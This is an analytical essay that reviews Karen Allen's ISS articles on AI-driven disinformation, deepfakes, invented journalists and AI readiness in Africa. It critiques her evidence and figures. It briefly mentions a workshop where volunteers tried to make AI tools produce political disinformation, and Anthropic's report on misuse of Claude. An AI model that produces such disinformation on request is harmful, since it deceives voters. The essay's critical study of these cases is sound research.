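# Karen Allen on artificial intelligence, African security and continental AI governance

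## Karen Allen and her writing on technology and security

Karen Allen is a former BBC foreign correspondent who writes about emerging threats in Africa for the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a research institute in Pretoria. She mainly argues that artificial intelligence reaches African states faster than they build the skills, data and laws to manage it, and that criminals, governments and foreign powers already exploit the gap. She worries about the lack of guardrails around AI, but writes that "the technology is not at fault" in *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists*, an April 2025 ISS article on fake reporters.

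Allen has written little about AI. It is the main subject of at least three short ISS articles, published between December 2024 and October 2026. She has also co-written a study of AI disinformation and another on the coverage of AI in Africa. Several of her other articles discuss AI in a paragraph or less. Her longest research projects are about election disinformation, much of it produced by paid human influencers, and her AI articles make more sense as a later extension of that work than as a separate theory.

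### Career and titles

Allen spent 25 years at BBC News. According to the World Bank's undated profile, *Karen Allen*, she was based in Kenya, South Africa and Afghanistan, with assignments in Libya, Iraq, Haiti and much of Europe. Agor's *Events by Karen Allen*, a profile on an events platform, lists her postings as East Africa correspondent in Nairobi, Southern Africa correspondent in Johannesburg and Kabul correspondent, and describes her as one of the first journalists to embed with troops in the Iraq war. Late in her BBC career she took a master's degree in international relations and contemporary war at King's College London, where she is also a visiting fellow in the Department of War Studies. She left the BBC in 2019 and joined the ISS that June.

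Allen's job title varies between sources, mostly because they date from different years. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *ISS Staff and Consultants*, she joined in June 2019 as Senior Research Advisor on emerging threats, in the office of the executive director. Her World Bank profile uses the same title, so it probably dates from her first years there. By the time she wrote *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?*, shortly before Nigeria's election of February 2023, she was signing as "Consultant, ISS Pretoria". The ISS staff page still listed her as a consultant in November 2026. The exception is *AI-powered disinformation* (June 2025), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which calls her a Senior Research Associate, though she had signed an ISS article as a consultant two months earlier. "Consultant" is the safer title for anything she wrote from 2023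 on.

Besides her ISS affiliation, Allen is listed in the Agor profile as a researcher at the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, and as founder and director of a consultancy, Karen Allen International. She is a different person from Nate Allen of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, who works on similar subjects.

### The ISS and its short articles

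The ISS is an African non-profit with offices in South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal. The World Economic Forum's *Institute for Security Studies Africa (ISS)* lists its fields as including transnational crime, migration, maritime security, peacekeeping and criminal justice. Its funding comes largely from Europe. The ISS credits a "Partnership Forum" made up of the European Union, the governments of Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, the Open Society Foundations, and the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation that also publicised the launch of Allen's study of Kenya's 2022 election.

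Russia often appears in her articles as the foreign villain, which may be partly connected to those funders. But she also writes about an Israeli firm that invented a journalist, American social media companies, and Kenyans and South Africans who run campaigns against their own compatriots.

Most of her writing on AI appears in ISS Today, the institute's series of short analysis articles. A typical article is about a thousand words long, discusses a recent event or report, quotes two or three experts and ends with recommendations for governments or companies. Other outlets then republish it. *Daily Maverick* in South Africa and *Premium Times* in Nigeria long held exclusive rights in their countries, but News24 had taken over the South African rights by mid-2026. Her article on AI-powered cyber threats appeared on the news site allAfrica on 13 October 2026 and on Polity, a South African policy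 site, the next day. A search for her work will therefore return several copies of the same article, which should be counted as one.

The format allows quick publication. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, issued a report in September 2026 on how people had misused the model. Few ministries would have read it, but by mid-October Allen had picked out the African cases and presented them to African officials in *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), published by the Institute for Security Studies.

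The article is much weaker as proof, because nearly all its evidence is Anthropic's own account of abuse on its own system. Her December 2024 case for South African AI rules, the Institute for Security Studies' *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa*, similarly relies on a report by the think tank Amani Africa, Amnesty International's findings about Myanmar, and an interview with the media policy expert Guy Berger. Her article on South Africa's anti-immigration protests of 30 June 2026, the Institute for Security Studies' *Lucrative online influence detected during South Africa's 30 June protests*, uses counts by the data firm Murmur Intelligence. Relying on such sources is not improper in a short policy article, but the claims are only as good as the sources, so a reader who wants to rely on a claim needs to check its source.

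The Institute for Security Studies' *SA's anti-immigration movement raises the stakes on social media* (2026), which Polity ran on 24 July, reports 3.6 million mentions of the anti-immigration campaign since January and a potential reach that "may run into billions". It credits the first figure to unnamed "monitors", so readers can't trace it to a source. Allen's article on the 30 June protests puts social media use at just over 40% of South Africans, so "billions" must count possible views, including repeated ones, rather than people.

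Her articles also contain small errors. The April 2025 article dates the Iraq war to 2002, but the invasion began in March 2003. The December 2024 article says the European Union's AI Act came into force in July 2024, but it did so on 1 August. Some of the experts she quotes work for organisations connected to her. The article on the 30 June protests quotes the director of the Stellenbosch centre that Agor lists among her affiliations, and the April 2025 article quotes the head of a media programme at the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, another German political foundation, which published her AI study. Neither article mentions a connection.

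### From biometrics to elections, 2020 to 2024

Allen's interest in how imported technology affects countries with weak regulation predates her interest in AI. In November 2020 ENACT, a project on transnational organised crime in which the ISS takes part, published two pieces she wrote with Isel van Zyl. In the first, on 11 November, they warned that African countries with weak regulation could become testing grounds for new biometric technologies, which identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. In the second, on 24 November, they examined links between organised crime and digital vigilantes in South Africa and Kenya, who use social media to expose or threaten people they believe to be wrongdoers, or to rally others against them. Allen returned to digital vigilantism with Lancaster and Machabaphala in *Social media vigilantism is alive and trending in South Africa*.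 They argued that platforms bear part of the responsibility and should act faster on requests to remove posts that incite violence, and learn more about the places where people use their products.

Her ISS job included cybercrime from early on. The World Bank profile describes her as advising policymakers on it and on the unintended consequences of other new technologies.

Allen then turned to elections. In an article before Nigeria's 2023 vote, she asked whether outsiders would try to inflame the country's ethnic and religious divisions online. The first large piece of research came that July, when Allen, le Roux and Beti (2023), in *A question of influence?*, examined Kenya's online debate before, during and after the August 2022 election. They described a market in which hashtags and tweets had a price and many people were ready to sell access to their followers. This was a standalone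 study rather than an ISS Today article, and co-author Jean le Roux is a disinformation researcher who also works with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. In a companion article, *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections*, published just before a seminar on 8 August 2023, Allen called the Kenyan operations largely home-grown and worried that hostile states, criminal groups or terrorists would copy them.

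Allen calls this kind of activity an "information operation", meaning an organised effort to influence a population by shaping or distorting the information it receives. Such an operation can spread falsehoods, or promote true material so heavily that people see nothing else. The April 2025 article uses the term interchangeably with "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), which covers only operations run by or for an outside power. The two terms need to be kept separate because most of the operators in her own Kenyan research were Kenyan, and rules against foreign meddling wouldn't have applied to them.

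AI first appears in this account in May 2024, on the eve of South Africa's national election. In *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service*, Allen (2024) wrote that the ISS was mapping disinformation and looking at how campaigners used generative AI. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind on request, such as an article, a photograph of something that never happened or an imitation of a politician's voice. At this point it was one item on the ISS's research list. Allen was at least as concerned that researchers were still negotiating with the platforms for access to their data, without which large-scale work was slow and expensive.

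### AI as a subject, 2024 to 2026

Allen's December 2024 article is the first of these to focus entirely on AI. South Africa had published a draft policy framework that October and opened it for comment. Allen (2024) signed the article, which *Daily Maverick* ran on 16 December, as "ISS consultant". She argues that South Africa needs its own AI rules soon and should judge them by their effect on human security. Human security means that people are safe and their rights hold, including against their own government, whereas national security concerns the safety of the state and its borders. Allen therefore asks whether AI will deepen inequalities of class and race, whether it carries biases from the countries that built it, and whether citizens can find out what data the state collects about them and why.

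Allen and le Roux's election study, *Under the influence?*, came out soon after. It examines the tactics, narratives and actors behind online disinformation in South Africa's 2024 vote. The Institute for Security Studies' video of the launch, *How did online disinformation shape South Africa's May 2024 election?* (2025), went up on 7 February 2025. Allen's first career shows most in the "counterfeit journalists" article, which followed in April. She begins with notebooks and coins for the phone box, moves on to satellite links and 24-hour news, and argues that each new tool left the principles of journalism intact until people began using AI to impersonate journalists. Much of the article relies on "a recent Konrad Adenauer Foundation report", which she cites without a title or author. She may well have co-written it herself, since in June 2025 DW presented her as co-author of *AI-Generated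 Disinformation in Europe and Africa*, a foundation report that draws on recent elections in Nigeria and South Africa.

Allen then wrote less about AI again for about a year. Her Institute for Security Studies author page shows that in 2025 and 2026 she wrote about South Africa's G20 presidency, broadband access, women who report on the war in Sudan, and the spread of Ukrainian technology and expertise among African armies and armed groups. AI is a minor topic in her two articles on the anti-immigration protests of mid-2026. One mentions AI-generated TikTok videos of an activist facing down a police officer, which she calls clearly fake. Both articles focus more on digital vigilantism, a subject of her 2020 work.

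On 6 October 2026, Allen published an article on how Russian military recruiters use Western technology platforms. Her article on AI-powered cyber threats followed a week later. By late November she had published two more, one on rival political networks that used deceptive campaigns and AI-generated content during elections, and the other on the growing number of armed drones on both sides of a conflict.

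### What the AI articles inherit

Allen's worry about weak regulation has barely changed in six years. In 2020 she expressed it as a forecast about biometric systems. In December 2024 she complained that South Africa had taken no steps to ban AI technologies it considers unsafe, and contrasted this with the EU's upcoming ban on several uses, including biometric identification in public places. By October 2026 she was writing of "regulatory lethargy" across Africa.

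Her view of imported technology is less settled. In the December 2024 article, Allen stresses that South Africa's AI comes largely from abroad, and she includes Berger's argument that such tools are not neutral because they have built-in linguistic, cultural and algorithmic bias. Four months later, she described the technology as "not at fault". Both views can be right, but about different harms. A propagandist who uses a writing tool to invent a reporter is misusing it, while a system that works badly for people missing from its training data does harm even when used honestly. Allen doesn't distinguish between these harms, although they need different remedies, since rules on misuse don't address the second.

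The cyber threats article covers most of her subjects: hacking, the surveillance of opposition figures in Mali, Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, and paid-style influence campaigns in Kenya, for which she links to her 2023 study. She argues that AI matters mainly as "a scaling tool" that lets people do more of what they already did. This fits the wider research. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish between AI that helps people produce content, centrally managed networks of invented personas, and "swarms" of AI agents that coordinate and adapt over time. They see no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. In the campaigns Allen describes, people are in charge and a model does the drafting and some of the planning.

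The scaling is hard to measure. Her article reports 318 fabricated news articles in one network and tweets written in batches of 50 in another. Those are counts of what AI produced, but Kenya's paid influencers were already producing plenty without it in 2022. To know how much AI has added, someone would have to compare its output with theirs.

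## How AI is used to deceive, watch and attack in Africa

In her April 2025 article for the Institute for Security Studies, Allen names three ways to pollute what people know: distorting what they see or read, manipulating how it reaches them, and impersonating the person who delivers it. These methods cover nearly every African case she has written about, but none of them requires AI, and some of her cases didn't involve it.

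Allen relies on six cases in her two articles. AI produced pro-government posts in Rwanda, videos of invented supporters of Burkina Faso's junta, and a fake Donald Trump endorsement in South Africa. AI may also have produced a recording of a Sudanese general. The reporters who exposed an invented French-Ghanaian journalist did not identify any AI tool, and there is no sign that the pro-Russian "ghost reporters" of West Africa involved one.

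### The 2025 study of Europe and Africa

Most of these cases also appear in *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring, 2025), a longer report for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation that collects more than 100 cases. Allen covered Africa, and Christopher Nehring, a researcher at the Cyberintelligence Institute in Frankfurt, covered Europe. This is the report that Allen's April 2025 article quotes without naming, since the quotations match its text.

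The two worked from press reports, earlier research, surveys, laws and interviews, and gathered no social media data of their own. They also ran a workshop in which volunteers tried to make popular AI tools produce political disinformation about Africa. The African cases come mainly from Sudan, Mauritius, Burkina Faso, Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria.

Allen and Nehring's findings are less alarming than Allen's articles. AI disinformation stayed limited in quantity, quality and impact during 2023 and 2024, and no campaign combined all of AI's supposed advantages, such as speed, tailored messages and automated accounts. In Africa the most common visual fake was still the "cheapfake", which is old footage with a false caption or a crude edit that needs no AI. Allen and Nehring put this down partly to the lack of African AI tools and the effort needed to make a good deepfake. Expensive internet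 access also slowed the spread, as Gerhäusser and Schwikowski (2025) reported in *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections*.

Some of those constraints have surely weakened. Allen and Nehring cite experiments in which the cost of running an automated fake news site fell from $400 in 2023 to $105 in 2024, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

Allen and Nehring admit the study's biggest weakness, which is that no method reliably detects AI content, people rarely examine a fake until it spreads, and African researchers lack the access to platform data that European ones have. They nevertheless call their cases "a representative choice". They can't know that, because the fakes that come to light are the popular and clumsy ones. Rwanda's operators left their instructions to the chatbot in the posts, and the Burkina Faso avatars mispronounced words. A careful operator with a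 small audience would probably not appear in the study.

### Altered recordings and images

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Allen's most serious example is from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since 2023. In her December 2024 article for the Institute for Security Studies, she wrote about AI-generated recordings in which a military leader appeared to order the killing of civilians. She thought the recordings could have real-world consequences.

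The recording appeared in March 2024 on the X account of a television and radio presenter, according to African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*. It drew 230,000 views, and hundreds of people, including well-known politicians, shared it. But the article cites no forensic test showing that AI made the voice. It quotes Mohamed Sabry, a Sudanese AI researcher at Dublin City University, who says that cloning tools handled Sudanese dialects badly and produced a robotic tone that even inexperienced listeners noticed. So either people shared a poor fake, or this was an unusually good one that someone should have examined. Neither Allen nor African Arguments identifies anyone who acted on the recording.

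The evidence is better for a series of "leaked" recordings of Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former ruler, on TikTok in 2023. Allen and Nehring report that the BBC matched one of them to a Sudanese commentator's broadcast from two days earlier. The words were identical and the clips played in perfect sync, which suggests that someone ran the commentator's speech through voice-conversion software. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan's digital war* (2026) reports that both sides in the war were still running disinformation operations in June 2026.

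The Trump video is much better documented and much less alarming. The fake showed Trump backing uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party of South Africa's former president Jacob Zuma, before the May 2024 election. Fact-checkers at Africa Check traced the footage to a 2017 NBC interview. Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, shared the video, and tens of thousands of X users saw it. Allen and Nehring had access to unpublished data, analysed by Murmur Intelligence for the ISS, which showed that the video circulated mostly among MK supporters and that interest in such fakes peaked and then fell quickly. A fake endorsement that mainly reaches a party's own supporters is unlikely to win many new votes. Of some 250 complaints that voters sent to Real411, a South African site for reporting harmful election content, seven concerned AI.

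Similar fakes appeared during Nigeria's 2023 election, including videos of Trump and Elon Musk endorsing the candidate Peter Obi. Hannah Ajakaiye, who investigated them, believed that Obi's followers made them without orders from his campaign. The study also describes a cheapfake video that supposedly showed the governor of Borno State buying voter cards from displaced people. The cards were actually aid vouchers. The study repeats a fact-checker's figures of 300,000 reactions and 60,000 views for one post of the video, but both figures can be right only if most people who reacted hadn't watched it.

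AI videos that appeared after the study have reached a far larger audience than the South African cases it covers. Since 2025 they have promoted Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta chief* (2025) describes fabricated praise from pop stars and Pope Leo XIV. One copy of a fake Traoré speech, more than 25 minutes long, had 626,000 likes on Facebook when Full Fact published *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*. New Lines Magazine also found AI videos that glorify Mali's military ruler and both of Sudan's rival generals. Most of this material flatters a man already in power, so it is closer to traditional state propaganda than to election meddling.

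### Flooding the platforms

Social media platforms rank posts partly by how many likes, shares and reposts they get. An operator with many accounts can therefore push one message up the rankings and others down without posting anything false.

Allen cites a network of X accounts that used ChatGPT to write large numbers of posts supporting Rwanda's government. The posts praised President Paul Kagame and the government's successes, and presented its side of the conflict in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. Researchers at Clemson University in the United States identified the network from shared hashtags and from prompts left in the posts by mistake. Of Allen's political cases, this one has the firmest evidence that AI was used, and it fits her view of AI as a scaling tool.

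Allen claims more about the campaign's effect than the evidence supports. In December 2024 she wrote that the network used AI to overwhelm the ranking systems and "drown out dissenting voices". Allen and Nehring describe that only as the network's apparent aim, and their account of the network gives no audience figures. Showing that it worked would require measuring how often users saw critical posts with and without the campaign. Allen also told Gerhäusser and Schwikowski that images and text from Rwandan accounts had influenced public opinion during the fighting in eastern Congo, but their article gives no measurement of that either.

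It is harder to establish whether foreign powers are using AI. Allen and Nehring wrote that nobody had caught Russia or China using it in their African campaigns, though they added that this might only reflect a lack of monitoring. Yet DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content* (2024) had already described accounts promoting Vladimir Putin, at least eight of which appeared to use AI for narration and scripts. This doesn't contradict Allen and Nehring outright, because the accounts may not have been working for him. But by October 2026 Allen was citing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic among Anthropic's examples of AI misuse, so the earlier caution about monitoring seems justified.

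The Institute of Development Studies' *African elections under rising threat from online disinformation* (2024) reports that domestic politicians were also running increasingly sophisticated campaigns on Facebook and X. In an interview for the study, Guy Berger doubted that most African parties were using ChatGPT to tailor messages. They still worked mainly from polls and surveys.

### Invented journalists

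Allen's April 2025 article is about impersonation, the topic on which she most often fails to distinguish AI from older methods of deception. She presents "AI-driven avatar journalists" as a trend across Africa. Her main example is Anita Pettit, a fictitious French-Ghanaian investigative reporter created by the Israeli firm Percepto International.

Daily Maverick's *Age of Disinformation* describes how 30 newsrooms exposed Pettit after a six-month undercover investigation. Percepto had built her from stolen photographs of at least three women, with the faces altered by software, though the investigators name no AI tool. Most of the text on her website came from real French newspapers. Percepto's chief executive, Royi Burstien, told undercover reporters that the firm had operated her since 2019. That also contradicts Allen's chronology. She writes that the tactic "appears to mimic the earlier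 use" of fake people in Burkina Faso, but those videos surfaced in January 2023.

Nobody knows how many people read Pettit's work. The figure of 10.2 million is the combined audience of the outlets that carried it. Burstien's stories of her success were a sales pitch to people he thought were clients, and Percepto later denied creating her.

The most serious harm in the investigation came from an article in a real French magazine, *Valeurs Actuelles*, that linked the Red Cross to terrorists in Burkina Faso. Burstien boasted that Percepto had placed it. The Red Cross said the article provoked violent comments and made it fear for its staff. A month later its president met Burkina Faso's president. Percepto did not need AI because it had a sympathetic magazine and secret recordings.

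The Burkina Faso videos did use AI. They showed figures who called themselves Pan-Africanists, not journalists, and urged the country to support Traoré's junta. Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that the videos came from Synthesia, a service that makes on-screen figures read scripts. Synthesia banned the customer but would not name them. In April 2025 Allen called the figures "literal international actors", although she had told DW in February that they were avatars, not real people.

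Some people blamed Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, without evidence. Allen and Nehring note that nobody has proved the link, but later write that the campaign bears "all the hallmarks of a Russian influence operation". That claim is too strong, because the only solid clue to who made the videos is a customer record that Synthesia won't release. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, told Vice that she would be surprised if anyone had fallen for the videos.

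The "ghost reporters" show that the method works well without AI. In *The 'ghost reporters' writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa*, Ritzen (2025) identified more than 15 apparently invented writers and at least 200 articles, published in more than a dozen countries since early 2021. A Togolese journalist sent some of the articles to newspapers and paid for their publication, about $80 in one case. Traces of Cyrillic script in the files suggested a link to Russia, though the journalist denied taking part in any campaign.

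The photographs of the most prolific ghost reporter, Gregoire Cyrille Dongobada, showed a Central African teacher and football referee who died in 2020. Allen writes that the operation used "the identities of deceased people", but Ritzen documents only the use of one dead man's photographs. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz told him she was surprised that the operators hadn't used a living person's profile or, potentially, AI. The operators needed an editor who was short of money, and labels on AI content would not have stopped them.

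People use AI to impersonate real African journalists, mostly for money. Fraudsters have used deepfakes of the South African news presenter Leanne Manas to sell slimming products and fake investments. Allen and Nehring conclude that criminals on both continents use deepfakes for fraud and bullying, including fake pornography of women in public life, far more often than anyone uses them for political disinformation. Allen's own articles are mostly about politics, so they could easily give readers the opposite impression.

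### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also let guilty people dismiss real evidence as an AI fake. This advantage, known as the "liar's dividend", requires only that the public knows such fakes exist.

In Sudan, supporters of the army claimed that recordings of the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, were AI fakes and that he was dead. Independent analysis found the recordings authentic. In Mauritius, leaked phone calls involving politicians, police officers and journalists appeared online before the November 2024 election. In one, a police officer allegedly asked a doctor to alter a report on a death in custody. The authorities dismissed the material as AI-generated and blocked social media.

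The prime minister then lost an election he had been expected to win. Allen and Nehring call this the only African case in which AI disinformation seems to have made a decisive difference. That description is odd, because no one had used AI to make anything. The leaks and the shutdown were both damaging scandals, and the study doesn't separate their effects from that of the false excuse. Still, the case is a useful warning that laws against deepfakes can give governments a new pretext for censorship.

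### Effects on votes and beliefs

The ISS study of South Africa's 2024 election is the strongest evidence Allen offers against her own worries. In April 2025 she reported its finding that professional journalism acted as a "bulwark" against disinformation campaigns. That is plausible, since fact-checkers quickly exposed the Trump and Eminem videos. But she doesn't explain how the researchers separated the work of journalists from other causes, and journalists had little AI material to counter. The same article quotes a senior editor whose young reporters struggled to understand their role in the democratic process. Newsrooms are also shrinking, so any protection journalism provided in 2024 may not last.

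Allen and Nehring cite a 2024 survey of about 500 people in five African countries, in which 84% relied mainly on social media for news. Professional reporters can't correct a false story for people who never see their work. The sample is too small to say much about any one country.

Measuring the effect on votes is even harder. Nehring and a colleague judge the effect of a deepfake released late in a campaign by comparing the last polls before it appeared with the official result. This can reveal a sudden swing, but polling errors and voters deciding late can produce the same gap. Allen and Nehring found no European election that AI disinformation had demonstrably overturned, and they concede that the method misses slow effects such as a loss of trust.

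Recent reporting contains more warnings about AI disinformation than measurements of its effects. Ahead of South Africa's municipal elections, Mzekandaba (2026), in *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*, quoted the researcher Tom Gshlain on how low-cost AI tools let malicious actors deceive large numbers of people. allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026) raises similar fears about Nigeria's 2027 vote. The Institute for Security Studies' unsigned article *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* asserts an effect in its title but doesn't measure it. Measuring that effect would be hard in Burkina Faso, where the junta has banned political parties and abolished the electoral commission.

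There appears to be no study from 2026 that measures how AI fakes change African votes or beliefs. The available evidence suggests that many people accept propaganda because they already agree with it, in which case exposing a fake will often change few minds. Justin Yarga, an exiled Burkinabe journalist, told DW that when he exposed the junta's media campaign, readers said they didn't care if it was propaganda, because the government was right about France. Allen and Nehring also cite research in which Africans' existing worldviews shaped their opinions of global events more than social media messages did.

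### Surveillance, drones and the benefits of AI

Allen has written much less about AI used to watch people, a subject she has raised only briefly, three times in six years. Her 2020 warning with Isel van Zyl concerned biometric technology, some of which uses AI to recognise faces. Her December 2024 article mentions biometrics only in its sentence about the European Union's bans. Her October 2026 article gives a more direct example of AI used on behalf of a state, the surveillance of opposition figures in Mali.

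Readers learn even less about AI from her work on drones. Her late 2026 article is about the spread of armed drones, which a person can fly by remote control with no AI on board. In Sudan, the RSF has used Chinese-made drones and tried to kill the army's leader with one in 2024, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Such weapons are a far more immediate danger than a fake recording, but they belong in a discussion of AI only if software helps to choose or track the target.

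Nearly all the benefits of AI that Allen names are economic or social. Her December 2024 article cites a forecast that AI innovation would generate $1.2 trillion for Africa by 2030, and her study with Nehring lists benefits in healthcare, agriculture, education and finance. The only security benefit in the December article is peacebuilding. She mentions it in half a sentence, citing Amani Africa, and turns to deepfakes without explaining how AI would help to build peace.

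Neither that article nor the one from April 2025 discusses military AI, such as software that selects targets or analyses intelligence. This is a large gap for a writer on African security, and her articles on drones don't fill it.

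## Readiness, foreign technology and control of data

Allen's fullest explanation of why African states struggle to manage AI is in her December 2024 article for the Institute for Security Studies. Foreign companies build most of the tools and train them largely on data from outside Africa, so the tools may carry biases from the countries where they were built. Much of Africa's data is stored in data centres abroad, which raises the question of who owns it. African states also lack the research to understand how AI affects their societies.

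Most of the arguments in this section are Allen's own, including those about foreign storage, foreign competition for African data and the shortage of research. On bias, she asks only how to minimise it. Guy Berger told her that the tools are biased and that Africans struggle to get data from social media platforms.

These problems are less closely connected than the article suggests. A country could store every record at home and still rely on a biased foreign model, or have excellent researchers and no data centres.

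### Bias in imported tools

Berger lists linguistic, cultural and algorithmic bias but doesn't define them in the article. Linguistic bias can arise because a language model learns from text and usually works worse in languages with little text online. The model also picks up the assumptions of the people who wrote that text, which is one source of cultural bias. Algorithmic bias can come from design decisions, such as which posts a ranking system rewards. Berger finds these biases in foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems, and in the applications built on them. An African start-up that builds on an American model may therefore inherit its biases.

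Neither Allen nor Berger gives any measurements. In the World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) cites research that found higher use of generative AI in countries with high English proficiency. That fits Berger's point about language, though those countries may differ in other ways.

Allen proposes training AI tools on data that reflects the places where people use them. She wants governments and universities to push for data access and support local developers. This should help with language, but a speaker quoted in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) warned that it also matters who does the training. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the speaker expected cultural bias to harm the people who speak them if only outsiders trained AI on those languages. Local data also does little to address design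 decisions. If foreign companies keep building the main models, improving them for African users means giving those companies more African data, which worries Allen elsewhere in the article.

### Measuring readiness

Allen illustrates the lack of preparation with a chart of AI readiness, meaning how well a country's infrastructure, skills, innovation and laws equip it to use and govern AI. Her text doesn't name the chart's source, but it is almost certainly the International Monetary Fund (IMF), because her four headings match almost word for word the four dimensions in the IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*.

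The IMF scored 174 countries as of 2023. It starts with indicators such as the number of internet users per 100 people, and rescales each one so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

(country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the lowest country had 10 internet users per 100 people and the highest had 100, a country with 55 would score 45 ÷ 90, or 0.5. The IMF averages the rescaled indicators within each dimension and then averages the four dimensions, so each dimension can add at most 0.25 to the total.

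The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya ranks second in Africa on AI preparedness* gives Kenya an overall score of 0.45, so its four dimension scores must add up to about 1.80 out of a possible 4. If Kenya gained 0.20 on legal frameworks and nothing else changed, the sum would rise to 2.00 and the overall score to 0.50, level with South Africa.

Passing an AI law wouldn't necessarily produce that gain. The legal dimension measures how well a country's laws adapt to digital business, how effective its government is, and how far citizens have a voice and can hold it to account. The IMF bases all of this on surveys of perceptions, and none of it records whether a country has AI rules. Other parts of the index cover landline telephones and the reliability of the post, but not whether a state can test an AI system for bias. The IMF designed the index to assess how easily an economy could adopt AI, and it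 is a reasonable guide to that, but a poor one to the research capacity that Allen says is missing.

The IMF also advises against using the index to rank countries, and the press coverage illustrates the problems with doing so. The Eastleigh Voice puts Kenya second in Africa, but BusinessDay gives Seychelles (0.53) and Mauritius (0.52) higher scores than Kenya. The Eastleigh Voice also reports scores of 0.11 for South Sudan and 0.20 for Somalia. On 23 December 2024, a week after *Daily Maverick* ran Allen's article, the IMF withdrew both countries' overall scores because it had too little data.

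*AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) gives average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. South Africa is slightly above the emerging-market average. Rwanda, at 0.44, is far above the low-income average, while Ethiopia, at 0.25, is below it. These differences make "Africa" too broad a category for a statement about readiness.

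The order is different in a newer index, the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Kenya ranks 65th of 195 countries, South Africa 67th, Mauritius 71st and Nigeria 72nd, iAfrica reports. Oxford Insights assesses how prepared governments are to use AI in public services, so Kenya can lead in this index and trail in the IMF's. The region is clearly weak on infrastructure. South Africa has the best infrastructure score in sub-Saharan Africa, 55.23 out of 100, compared with 89.27 for the United States.

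A lecture in the Social Science Research Council's *Flows Before Borders* (2026) criticises the habit of defining Africa by what it lacks, such as capital, computing power and expertise, and argues that twenty years of digital change justify a different view. Allen's article is open to this criticism. She mentions that Nigeria, Mauritius and Rwanda are developing AI policies, but her chart can't show how well a country uses the resources it has.

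Mandon predicts each country's IMF score from the complexity of its economy, meaning how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are. Mandon then identifies countries that score above their prediction and above both the average and median for their income group. Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and Tunisia all qualify, and Rwanda is the only low-income country in the world that does.

Mandon's explanation for their success is less convincing. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon credits regulation above all, and points to the Responsible AI Offices and privacy laws in Ghana and Rwanda. The IMF doesn't count such offices or laws, so a high score can't show that they worked. It may only show that people think well of the government. Mandon also finds that life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 help to predict a country's score today, none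 of which current ministers chose. And because the method reuses the IMF's data, it misses any African progress that the IMF failed to measure.

### The $1.2 trillion forecast

Allen balances these weaknesses with her forecast of $1.2 trillion for Africa by 2030, which she equates with a 5.6% rise in the continent's GDP. Both numbers match estimates by the accounting firm PwC, but PwC calculated them for a larger group of markets that its model treats as one region. PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017) labels this region "Rest of world", and the technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), defines it as "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets".

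Allen's figures of $1.2 trillion and 5.6% can't both be true. An economy would have to be worth about $21 trillion for $1.2 trillion to be 5.6% of it, but ATQ News puts Africa's GDP in 2026 at about $3.6 trillion. A 5.6% rise on that would be about $200 billion, and a rise of $1.2 trillion would be an increase of a third.

Allen wasn't the first to make this mistake. According to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024), the United Nations Development Programme cited PwC in June 2024 for the same figure, also for Africa alone. She may have picked it up from there or from one of the many people who repeated it.

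PwC's economists also presented the number as an estimate of the "size of the economic prize" if everything else stayed as expected, not as a growth forecast, and they made it before generative AI existed in anything like its current form. Of the 5.6%, 4.5 percentage points come from better and more varied products, which depend heavily on new firms entering the market. PwC assumed that firms could enter and compete as easily as before, but warned that this might not hold if companies kept almost exclusive ownership of data. This matters a great deal for Allen's argument because she worries about who owns Africa's data, yet quotes a figure based on the assumption that data ownership won't make it harder for new firms to compete.

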